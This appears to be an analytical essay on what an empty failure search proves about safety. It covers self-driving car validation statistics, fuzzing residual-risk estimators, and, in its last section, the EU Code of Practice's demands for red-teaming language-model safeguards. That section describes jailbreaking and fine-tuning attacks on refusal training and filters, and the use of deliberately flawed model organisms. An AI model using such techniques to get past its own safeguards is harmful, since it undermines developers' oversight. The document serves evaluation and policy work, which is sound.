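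For claim A, the team varied clothing brightness but not colour. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls that his team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) also gives examples of software missing a person next to a light pole or an object in front of a dark vehicle. A search that puts every pedestrian on an empty pavement cannot find failures of this kind.

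*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) distinguishes corner cases from edge cases. A corner case is a rare combination of ordinary conditions, such as ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. An edge case is a rare situation that needs special design work before the car can handle it safely. Search is a good way to find corner cases that are also edge cases because it can try many combinations. Other edge cases involve something new, such as a unique road sign, or a condition that looks unremarkable to people, such as light haze. UL 4600's prompts help with these by reminding engineers of factors they might have left out of the search. Slides from the safety company Edge Case Research (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) use the hashtag "#DidYouThinkofThat?" to summarise the purpose of these lists of prompts.

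Suppose engineers keep finding surprises and fixing them. Koopman argues that this may barely improve safety if the surprises come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a huge number of very rare types together make up a large share of the risk. The following table compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 hours:

| | 100 types of surprise, each once in 100,000 hours | 1 million types, each once in a billion hours |
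|---|---|---|
| Before any fixes | One surprise in 1,000 hours | One surprise in 1,000 hours |
| After engineers fix 50 types | One in 2,000 hours | Still one in 1,000 hours (0.005% fewer) |
| Types that turn up in 1 million hours of driving | Practically all 100 | About 1,000 |
| After engineers fix all of those | Almost none | One in 1,001 hours |

Fixing 50 types halves the first car's risk and leaves the second's almost unchanged. Koopman gives a similar example in miles. If there are 100 types and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a billion-mile test reveals each type about ten times. If there are 100,000 types and each occurs once in 100 billion miles, the same test reveals 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

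Even if a search algorithm found ten times as many types for the second car as the million hours of driving did, fixing all 10,000 would remove only 1% of the risk. For ISO 21448, Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be confident may be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

The argument depends on how many types of surprise one repair removes. If engineers retrain the detector on a wide variety of unusual clothing, they may fix 10,000 types at once, and 50 such repairs would halve the second car's risk as well. Koopman partly accepts this point, writing in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that it will help to generalise from road data to classes of unusual situations. The title of his slide on the real world also has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and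 his numbers are illustrative.

The rate at which new surprises arrive gives developers some idea of how a car's risk is distributed. If each new surprise takes longer to arrive as engineers fix the earlier ones, the risk is probably concentrated in a limited number of types. If surprises keep arriving at the same rate and hardly any resemble earlier ones, the tail is heavy, and a clean re-run of the search is weak evidence that the overall risk has fallen.

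### Safety performance indicators

Claim D covers what happens if the other claims are wrong. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to their claims. These are measured quantities with limits, and a breach of a limit shows that the claim is false. Fratrik and Nneji list three uses for the indicators: checking whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

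For the dusk claim, the obvious indicator is the number of late detections per 10,000 encounters. After launch, a fleet of 50 cars with a combined 5,000 encounters a day should have at most about 3.5 late detections a week on average. A fleet at that limit would have ten or more in a week only about once in 300 weeks, so ten in one week would be good grounds for treating the main claim as false.

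A car cannot record a pedestrian that it never detects. Developers can partly get around this by checking stored sensor data from before each detection. If the car first recognises someone at 18 metres, they can check whether that person was in plain view at 60 metres. For people the software never detects, developers need an independent source, such as a sample of recordings that humans review.

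Engineers can also use indicators to test the search directly, by recording how often real conditions fall outside the ranges the algorithm searched and how much detection distances differ between the field and the simulator. If the real distances are consistently 8 metres shorter, a search that found no failures no longer counts as evidence, even if no pedestrian has been in danger. ISO 21448 also calls for field monitoring, but a UL 4600 indicator is tied to a particular claim, so an alert shows which part of the argument has failed.

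Monitoring works badly when many cars meet the same surprise at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of unfamiliar-looking pedestrians on Halloween. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each meet 30 people in costume between five and eight in the evening, and the software detects 1 in 1,000 of those people late. That makes 30 late detections, and engineers could not retrain the software before the evening was over. For such surprises, the developer needs a measure that works immediately, such as lower speeds that day.

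### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner argue that only large-scale operation can provide enough data to show that a self-driving car is safe, but a developer needs that data to justify large-scale operation. They propose an approach called positive trust balance, in which the developer launches when it has good reason to expect an acceptable risk, acknowledges that the uncertainty is large, and commits to reducing it with data from operation.

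In this approach, developers validate the car before launch as far as is reasonably practicable, follow sound engineering practice, use indicators to learn from operation, and maintain a culture in which safety concerns lead to action. Search mainly contributes to validation before launch. It can lower the expected risk, because engineers fix the failures it finds, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty about failures that nobody thought to look for.

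The proposal relies on near misses being much more common than injuries. Suppose the tolerated rate is one serious injury in 10 million km, the car is five times worse, and there are 100 near misses for every injury. A pilot fleet of 50 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would have about 15 near misses in a month instead of the expected 3. The developer would have a strong warning, and the chance of a serious injury in that month would be about 14%. With 5,000 cars, the warning would come within a day, but about seven people would be seriously injured if the developer kept the cars on the road during a two-week repair.

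Critics can reply that this moves the discovery of hazards onto public roads, where pedestrians have not agreed to take part. The example gives this objection some force, since 14% is not zero and someone other than the developer bears the risk. Koopman himself rejects some similar plans. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that phased deployment and other ways of building up a safety claim from road experience will not work as developers hope, and he calls safety testing without a driver unsafe.

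These positions are compatible if the developer already has good evidence of acceptable safety before it removes the driver. Koopman and Wagner state that developers should not lower their initial goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. But whether a launch is responsible or an experiment on the public then depends on how honest the developer's initial expectation of safety is. If a search finds no failures but nobody has measured its ability to find them, the result can make that expectation look better supported than it is and put other road users at risk.

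A heavy tail makes the commitment to later improvement less reassuring, because fixing any one type of near miss hardly lowers the total rate. Indicators still measure that rate correctly. If the car turns out to be five times too dangerous, the developer would have to slow it down, restrict where and when it drives, or withdraw it. An assessor should therefore ask which of these the developer has committed to, and at what threshold.

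### Experience with the standard

Published work on applying UL 4600 has focused mainly on how to organise the argument. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) combine the two documents because they consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for higher levels of automation. UL 4600 provides the structure of claims and evidence, and ISO 5083 provides risk criteria and validation metrics. The combination does not settle how much credit search results deserve. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* observes that manufacturers often publish their safety approach as text-based reports. Such reports may describe a search at length without showing which claim it supports.

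In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Waymo had claimed 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving by the previous July. Those miles were evidence about ordinary traffic, but not much evidence about an event that affected a whole city at once.

Repairs can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in software that learns the whole driving task from data, though he calls this speculation. The case counts against the assumption that engineers can remove a failure once they have found it, and any credit for a search that led to repairs depends on that assumption. It is not evidence for a heavy tail, because school buses are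 common.

Koopman now expects that robotaxis will need remote assistants for a long time, because there are too many edge cases to train for. A human can decide whether a traffic light is red or a road is closed, if the car asks. But machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is about two seconds away. A developer therefore cannot use remote assistance to support the dusk claim. But it could use search to look for situations in which the car has time to ask for help but makes a mistake without asking.

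## Can search results yield a residual-risk figure?

Koopman and Wagner's approach to launching depends on an honest estimate of the car's risk beforehand. A developer with 10,000 search runs will want to get that estimate from them. Several statistical methods exist for this, but each requires information that search logs do not contain, such as how often each situation occurs in traffic.

### Reweighting the failures

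At the pedestrian crossing, the search hit the runners' failing region 300 times in 10,000 runs, although only 1 encounter in 100,000 falls in that region. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a concrete scenario $x$ in traffic and $q(x)$ its probability under the search (for continuous parameters, both are densities). If $f(x)$ is 1 when the car fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability after $n$ runs is

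$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the search produces a failing scenario 3,000 times as often as traffic does, that scenario counts as one three-thousandth of a failure. In the example, 3% of the runs landed in the region, so the average weight is 0.00001/0.03, or 0.000333. The weights of the 300 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

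If the runs are independent and the weights are all equal, 300 failures give the failure rate to within about 11% at 95% confidence. Random runs would need about 31 million encounters to reach the same precision.

Unequal weights can greatly reduce this precision. Suppose 299 failures each have a weight of 0.0001 and one, from a region that the search hardly visited, has a weight of 0.07. The estimate is again about 1 in 100,000, but that one failure contributes 70% of it, and a repeat that missed the region would give about 3 in a million. Engineers can detect this problem by calculating the effective number of failures, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights. Here it is about 2, so the 300 failures estimate the rate no more precisely than two equally weighted ones would.

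The more serious problem is a failing region that the search never samples. The formula is correct only if $q(x)>0$ for every failing scenario that occurs in traffic. Say the software also loses track of some pedestrians who step out when the car is 90 to 95 metres away, causing a failure in 1 encounter in 10,000. The search never samples those distances because the scores there indicate a large safety margin. The true failure probability is now 11 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 1 in 100,000, eleven times too low. The confidence interval is as narrow as before, and the error can't be detected from the log.

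A partial remedy is to draw a tenth of the runs at random from traffic. This guarantees that $q(x)$ is at least a tenth of $p(x)$, so no weight can exceed 10. However, 1,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of hitting the second region. If one hits it, that failure has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, nine times too high. Otherwise the estimate stays eleven times too low. It is correct on average over many campaigns, but a manufacturer runs only one. The random runs do provide an upper limit. If none of the 1,000 fails, the failure probability is below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That limit is 300 times the figure from the weighted failures, and a safety case should report both.

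Engineers also have to know $q$. A search that picks each test by a fixed rule, such as always testing where a model predicts the worst score, has no probability distribution to divide by. A search that alters and recombines earlier tests has one, but it changes with every run and the engineers may not have recorded it. It is cleaner to use the search to find failures, build a fixed distribution that favours the regions around them, and base the estimate only on fresh runs drawn from that distribution.

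Finally, $p$ has to be right. The example assumed that a pedestrian's speed is independent of the car's distance. If children tend to run out from between parked cars just ahead, runners at 25 to 30 metres might be three times as common as that assumption implies, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of three. More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because the simulator has no data on how people behave near parked cars.

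Weights become hard to control when there are many parameters. If the ratio of $p$ to $q$ for each of 20 independent parameters can lie anywhere between a half and two, the weight of a run can lie between about a millionth and a million. Betschinske and colleagues call choosing a suitable distribution the main challenge of importance sampling, particularly in high dimensions. Studies of simulated scenarios commonly use the method, but they found no implementation for road tests on deliberately difficult routes, where a manufacturer would need a joint distribution over road geometry, weather and traffic. They also warn that a route on which the car fails often may only be correlated with the failures, in which case reweighting by route would use the wrong variable.

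### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing scores each failure by how probable its steps are. This score is not the probability of failure, but developers may be tempted to report it that way because it looks closer to a risk figure than other search results do.

For continuous disturbances, the score is a product of probability densities, so it isn't a probability and its value depends on the units of measurement. If engineers express the noise in a distance sensor in centimetres instead of metres, each step's density falls by a factor of 100, and the score of a 20-step sequence falls by a factor of $10^{40}$. The algorithm depends only on the ranking of the failures, which stays the same.

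If the disturbances come in discrete steps, the score is the probability of a single path, and it can point in the opposite direction from the total probability of failure. Consider two versions of the driving software:

| | Most likely failure path | Number of failure paths, all about equally likely | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
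| Version B | 1 in 20 million | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Judged by its most likely failure, version B is twice as safe as version A. In use it fails 50 times as often.

The score does give a lower limit on how often the car fails. If the disturbance model is right, the developer can calculate this limit by adding up the probabilities of the distinct failing paths found so far. A sum above the acceptance criterion shows that the car is not safe enough, but a lower sum doesn't show that it is safe, because the search may have missed most of the failing paths.

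Structural engineers estimate the probability of failure from the most likely failure by assuming a shape for the boundary between safe and failing cases. They rescale the disturbances to independent standard normal variables, so the most likely failure is the one nearest the average case, at a distance $\beta$. If the boundary is flat, the probability of failure is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\beta = 4.26$, this is about 1 in 100,000. But if there are ten disturbances and the car fails in every direction beyond that distance, the probability is about 5%. The nearest failure is equally far away in both cases, so finding it does not show which probability is correct.

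Adaptive stress testing is better used as the first stage of importance sampling. The paths it finds are comparatively plausible, so they are good places to concentrate the fresh runs.

### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme-value analysis uses near-misses, which are much more common than failures, to estimate how often failures will happen. It needs a measure of closeness to failure. For false braking, this could be the collision threat that the software computes, scaled so that the car brakes at 1.

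The engineers choose a high threshold $u$ and look only at the events above it. Under fairly general conditions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y>y\mid Y>u)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the events become rarer, and the shape $\xi$ sets whether the tail is heavy or light. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-(y-u)/\sigma}$.

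Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 km and the threat value exceeds 0.7 in 200 events, by 0.04 on average, without ever reaching 1. All three curves in this table have that average:

| Shape $\xi$ | Scale $\sigma$ | Share of near-misses that reach 1 | Predicted false brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (heavier tail) | 0.036 | 1 in 430 | One in 0.2 million km |
| 0 | 0.040 | 1 in 1,800 | One in 0.9 million km |
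| −0.1 (lighter tail) | 0.044 | 1 in 94,000 | One in 47 million km |

With 200 events, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish these curves reliably. If the tolerated rate is one per million kilometres, the car fails by a factor of five, fails narrowly, or passes by a wide margin, depending on the curve. A manufacturer should report the whole range, which narrows only with more near-misses.

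Even so, the method can be useful, since demonstrating the tolerated rate directly takes 3 million event-free kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues describe how Åsljung and others used it to predict collisions from recorded driving. The predictions agreed with accident statistics, and the method needed considerably less driving than the standard test, but the results depended strongly on the measure of closeness and on choices made in the analysis. Schrimpf, who co-wrote the 2025 assessment, has proposed a measure for estimating false brakings in this way, but it requires access to values inside the software, which an outside assessor may not have.

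Extrapolation assumes that failures are extreme versions of near-misses. The failure with very slow pedestrians at the crossing violates this assumption because no near-miss precedes it, so a curve fitted to near-misses would leave it out.

Feeding the scores of search runs into the formula would also be wrong, because the algorithm's choices determine their distribution. The curve would describe how often the search comes close to failure. Search can instead test the assumption behind the extrapolation. If a search finds failures and the threat value rises steadily as the runs approach each of them, extrapolation is more credible. If the value jumps from 0.5 to 1 between neighbouring runs, the engineers need a different measure or shouldn't extrapolate.

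### Counting types seen only once

Importance sampling and extreme-value analysis both fail on kinds of failure that have left no trace in the data. Good–Turing estimation is a way of estimating how much is still missing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it from wartime code-breaking. If $f_1$ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in $n$ events, the probability that the next event belongs to a type not yet seen is approximately

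$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

For example, if a fleet records 5,000 events and 10 types appear only once, the next event has about a 0.2% chance of being of a new type. This estimate comes from removing one of the 5,000 events at random. Its type is missing from the other 4,999 only if it is one of the 10 that appeared once, and the probability of that is 10 in 5,000.

The formula requires no assumption about how many types exist, so it suits Koopman's heavy-tailed surprises. In the earlier example, a car with a million types of surprise meets about 1,000 of them in a million hours, nearly all just once, and Good–Turing estimation correctly gives one new type per 1,000 hours. The car with only 100 types meets each about ten times, so hardly any appear just once and the estimate is correctly close to zero.

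A safety case needs the rate of hazardous new types, but the 0.2% covers all new types, so it can serve as an upper limit, though often a loose one. Getting it down to 1 in a million takes at least a million events, even if only one type has appeared exactly once, so the method still requires a great deal of driving.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If engineers sort cut-ins only by whether the other vehicle is a car or a lorry, the polished tanker counts as a lorry, no type appears just once, and the estimate is zero. If they also record the weather, the time of day, the gap to the nearest metre and the paint colour, nearly every event is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. Engineers would have to fix the classification before seeing the data and explain why vehicles of the same type should affect the software in the same way.

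Betschinske and colleagues cite a related method, by Hauer and others, for calculating the probability that a data set still lacks a scenario type of a given frequency. This method also requires scenarios to be classified into types. If a type makes up 1 in 1,000 events, the chance that 5,000 independent events include none of that type is $0.999^{5000}$, or 0.7%. For a type that makes up 1 in 100,000, the chance is 95%.

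### When the sampler learns

Marcel Böhme brought these estimators into software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species and each test as a field observation. In this literature, residual risk means the probability that the next generated input triggers a bug that no earlier input triggered. This is narrower than ISO's residual risk because it leaves out severity and the conditions of use.

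When a test campaign has found no bugs, the tester can use the probability of discovering new behaviour, such as reaching new code, as an upper limit on the residual risk. An input that triggers a bug for the first time also counts as new behaviour, so testing discovers new behaviour at least as often as it discovers bugs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* presents Good–Turing estimation for this purpose.

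The derivation relies on all events coming from the same distribution. A blackbox fuzzer, which generates inputs without using the program's responses, roughly satisfies this condition. A greybox fuzzer violates it because it saves every input that reaches new code and creates later inputs by altering the saved ones.

Suppose a program crashes only if each byte of a four-byte input has a certain value. Purely random inputs trigger the crash once in 4.3 billion attempts on average. A greybox fuzzer saves an input that gets the first byte right, then one that gets two right, then one that gets three right. Changing one random byte of that last input to a random value crashes the program with a probability of 1 in 1,024. An estimate averaged over the whole campaign would be too low, because it would include the millions of earlier inputs that had almost no chance of causing the crash.

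In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that adaptive bias makes estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when such an estimate drops below the permitted risk may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Liyanage describes how they measured the error in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2021), a summary of his doctoral work. They modified LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, to compute the actual probability of a discovery and compared it with the estimates. In simulations, they also confirmed that the probability of finding a particular bug rises as the campaign goes on.

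Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of corrected estimator, Reset and Mean Local. Reset counts only the types that have appeared once since the fuzzer last saved a new input. Mean Local estimates the discovery probability separately for each saved input, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely the fuzzer is to choose that input.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, later tested both on eight real programs, with 24-hour campaigns and 20 repetitions for each program. They took the actual discovery probability from additional runs. Their results, averaged on a logarithmic scale over the eight programs, were:

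| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean Local with Lee and Böhme's correction | About 33 times too high |

Reset was designed to correct adaptive bias, but its estimates ranged from about 100 times too low for one program to almost 200,000 times too low for another. A tester who relied on it would stop far too early. Mean Local is safer because it overstates the risk, but an estimate 70 times too high could keep a team testing long after it has reached its target. Mean Local's estimates are too high partly because it assigns a 50% discovery probability to every saved input that the fuzzer has not yet tried.

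Lee and Böhme's correction addresses a separate flaw, which also affects non-adaptive fuzzing. One run can reach many pieces of code for the first time, and simple counting treats each as a separate discovery. In their imaginary example, the 100th run enters a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the estimated probability from 0.04 to an impossible 10.21. Counting the runs that contain such blocks, rather than the blocks themselves, gives 0.03. On the same eight programs without adaptation, this cut the median error to a fifth. The corrected estimate still far exceeded the actual probability of finding a bug, because most new code contains no bug. On four programs with real bugs, it was about 40 to 350 times too high, compared with about 125 to 3,600 times for the simple estimate.

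The same problem arises for a driving search. When a cluster of failing runs leads the algorithm to sample low sun more often, the chance of finding the next failure differs from the average over all logged runs. Dividing the number of failure types seen once by the number of runs therefore relies on an assumption that the search violates by design.

Even with the bias corrected, the result would be the probability that the next search run finds something new. This is useful in security, where it approximates the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor finds a vulnerability the assessor missed (Böhme, *Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Road risk, however, depends on how often cars run into a failure, which has no fixed relation to how easily an algorithm finds it in a simulator.

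Good–Turing figures from a search are therefore most useful for deciding when to stop searching. Liyanage reports that the discovery probability fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of inputs on a log-log plot. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained over 97% of the variation. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues reduced the error of such forecasts at least tenfold for four of five programs. A manufacturer could use similar forecasts to decide whether another week of computing is worthwhile. To estimate risk on the road, it should apply Good–Turing estimation to events from representative driving.

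### Putting the search into the prior

Search evidence can also influence a risk figure indirectly, by changing the engineers' confidence in the system's safety before the fleet test starts. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied to self-driving cars, combines this prior confidence with a record of failure-free operation.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could honestly provide. In the conservative version they state just one belief: with confidence $\theta$, the rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this belief and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Let $A$ be the tolerated rate, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. After a distance $\tau$ without an event, the confidence that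 the rate is at most $A$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon\tau}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon\tau}+(1-\theta)e^{-A\tau}}.$$

The least favourable prior puts all of the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, because good cars with that rate are the least likely to complete the test. It puts the remaining probability just above $A$, because unacceptable cars with rates there are the most likely to complete the test by luck.

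For a tolerated rate of one false braking per million kilometres and a belief about one per 10 million, the distances for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most one per 10 million km | Required distance without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million km |
| 50% | 3.3 million km |
| 70% | 2.3 million km |
| 90% | 0.8 million km |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.0 million kilometres from ISO's formula, because the 95% in that formula is not the level of confidence in a car that has passed.

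An empty search could raise $\theta$. Suppose the engineers consider it 50% likely that the car has a weakness that pushes its rate above one per 10 million. By the earlier formula for an empty search, a search with 90% power reduces that probability to 9%, so $\theta$ rises to 91% and the required distance falls from 3.3 to 0.7 million km. With 10% power, the distance falls only to 3.2 million km. The number of runs affects the result only through the power, which is why it was wrong to convert runs into kilometres.

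But the power has to cover every weakness that could raise the rate. If the search finds 90% of planted weaknesses, but half of the weaknesses that the engineers worry about would depend on factors missing from the simulator, its overall power is 45%. The required distance is then 2.6 million km instead of 0.7 million. The one-half figure is a guess that no experiment in the simulator can check. A difference of almost 2 million km therefore depends on a judgement about what the engineers have overlooked, and people make such judgements badly.

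ISO 21448 leaves some room for this approach, since it allows expert knowledge of similar systems to reduce the driving requirement. Betschinske and colleagues are sceptical, arguing that no standard method exists for turning such knowledge into a prior and that small software changes can make experience with an earlier system unrepresentative. The choice of prior can also reduce the required distance without any new evidence about the car. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians commonly use when they want to assume little, puts more weight on very low rates than a flat prior does. In the example above, it reduces the distance required at 95% confidence from 3.0 to 1.9 million km. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until a generally accepted method exists.

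The conservative version answers the objection that the choice of curve is arbitrary, because it always uses the worst one. But the engineers still choose $\theta$, and they could count the same search twice, first when choosing $\theta$ and again as new evidence. An assessor should ask them to write down $\theta$ before the search begins and to update it only by the measured power. If the search finds failures, the engineers shouldn't just fix them and keep the old $\theta$, since frequent failures are a reason to doubt the rest of the software too.

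### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues assessed whether various approaches, including most of the methods above, could reduce the road testing that ISO 21448's calculation requires. They rated each by whether engineers can quantify the saving, what threatens its validity, what is missing for practical use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

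| Approach | Where the saving comes from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the acceptance criterion | Not every false braking causes harm | The factors may depend on each other |
| Breaking down the hazardous behaviour | A precursor is more frequent than the behaviour itself | Data from older systems may not apply |
| Redundancy | Engineers test independent channels separately | Channels may fail for the same reason |
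| Lower certainty | A shorter test suffices | The result is less certain |
| Sequential testing | An event need not restart the test | The minimum distance hardly shrinks |
| Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts | No agreed way to choose the prior |
| High-yield routes | Cars drive where failures are likely | No proven correction for the choice of routes |
| Extreme-value analysis | Near-misses count | The result depends on the measure of closeness |
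| Virtual fleet test | Engineers replay old recordings | New sensors would have recorded something else |
| Scenario-based testing | Selected tests replace distance | No accepted threshold for coverage |

Only nine of them are really reduction approaches, because the group found nobody who proposes lowering the certainty. The group also notes that lowering it without good reason could look like negligence.

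The saving from breaking down the hazardous behaviour can shrink on closer inspection. Before an emergency braking system brakes falsely, it must falsely predict a collision, and most such predictions end before it brakes. Suppose at most 1 in 100 leads to braking. False brakings then stay below one per million kilometres if false predictions stay below one per 10,000 km. With an error probability of 2.5% for each of the two limits, the 1-in-100 proportion and the false-prediction rate, the overall confidence is at least 95%, and 37,000 km without a false prediction would be enough to support the limit on the rate.

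But the manufacturer also has to prove that only 1 in 100 false predictions leads to braking, which takes about 370 false predictions without a single braking. If false predictions occur once every 10,000 km, collecting that many takes 3.7 million km of driving, more than the original requirement. The manufacturer saves driving only if the predictions come from elsewhere, such as recordings from earlier models, and it must then show that the same share of them leads to braking as in the new car. A search cannot supply the 370 cases unless someone reweights them, because it looks for predictions that end in braking.

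Sequential testing evaluates the evidence after every kilometre, so a manufacturer can stop as soon as the result is clear. At 99% confidence, however, it could require less distance than the event-free standard test only if the manufacturer accepted a risk of about 92% that even a good car would fail. Its advantage is that a manufacturer can continue after an event instead of starting again from zero.

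Scenario-based testing is the approach closest to search. Betschinske and colleagues centre their account on a method by de Gelder and others that does produce a rate. Engineers list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how often the car meets each per hour, simulate its response, and add up the expected failures:

$$R=\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,P(F\mid s).$$

If the car meets two cut-ins an hour and fails in 6 of every million, cut-ins cause about one failure every 83,000 hours. A search could help find the values at which the car fails, and importance sampling could then provide $P(F\mid s)$. But a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, just as the unvisited region at the crossing added nothing to the weighted estimate. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant scenarios needs more research.

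In the study's assessment, none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing, and none is both generally accepted and fully formalised for this purpose. According to the study, it was also still unproven as of 2025 that scenario-based testing reduces total effort in industrial practice. Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the study and employed two of its authors. Because a supplier would benefit from shorter road tests, the negative finding carries some extra weight.

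The group sees the most promise in extreme-value analysis and in breaking down hazardous behaviour, since engineers can also learn from both how close the system comes to failing and why. It also considers combinations plausible, such as replaying recordings from deliberately difficult routes. The group expects some dependence on fleet tests to remain even if researchers solved the problems of scenario-based testing, because engineers need recorded traffic to check whether their scenarios cover enough of it.

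## What do rules and frameworks ask of red-teaming for language models?

Suppose a developer discovers that its new language model can write software that would shut down a hospital's network. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for such software and adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers. It then runs automated red-teaming for four weeks, and none of the 20,000 requests elicits a dangerous answer. The developer can hardly measure a failure rate in use, as a car manufacturer could with a test fleet, because the people who want such software are rare, disguise their requests and try something else when a request fails. It therefore has little evidence about its safeguards apart from this automated search.

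### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. The chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, while developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

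Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations that include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the closest the Code comes to ISO 21448's search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Red-teaming appears only in a list of example methods, next to benchmarks and simulations, so a developer could in principle satisfy Measure 3.2 without it.

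In practice the hospital developer could not avoid red-teaming. Its model has the dangerous capability, so the claim that the risk is acceptable depends on the refusal training and the filter. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test such safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaking (finding inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove them). The more the claim depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests must be. The Code does not specify whether people or software carry out the attacks, though it suggests qualifications for the evaluation team, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work.

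Under Appendix 3.4, "at least 20 business days" of effort is appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer's four weeks of attacks would meet that figure. But duration is a poor measure of a search's power, because a red team that keeps trying variations of one attack may find no more in 20 days than in two.

Appendix 3.2 sets a better standard, requiring testers to at least match the skills of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenario. However, the developer writes that scenario, and if it assumes a lone criminal, five testers working for 20 days may well be enough. The Code is much more precise about outsiders who try to steal the model, describing them as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. If "several" means four, such a group would put in about 800 working days, eight times as many as the five testers. The Code does not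 require a red team to match that group when testing a filter.

No provision states what a search that finds no failures supports, but several limit what it can support. Evaluations need internal validity, and the glossary lists measuring statistical power as one way to show it. For a red team, statistical power means its detection rate. The example methods also include model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The hospital developer could weaken its filter in a different way in each of ten copies and count how many copies the red team breaks, which would be equivalent to planting faults in driving software. But measuring power and using model organisms are only examples, so a developer can report 20,000 failed attempts without a detection rate.

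Measure 4.1 also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for evaluations that underestimate the model, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and people circumventing the safeguards. A developer could base the margin on a measurement of its red team's power, but without that measurement it would be guessing. The Code accepts a risk estimate as coarse as "moderate".

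If 200 of the 20,000 requests had worked, the developer's obligations under the Code would depend on whether the overall risk was still acceptable. The Code does not require the developer to fix all 200. If the risk was no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 would require the developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

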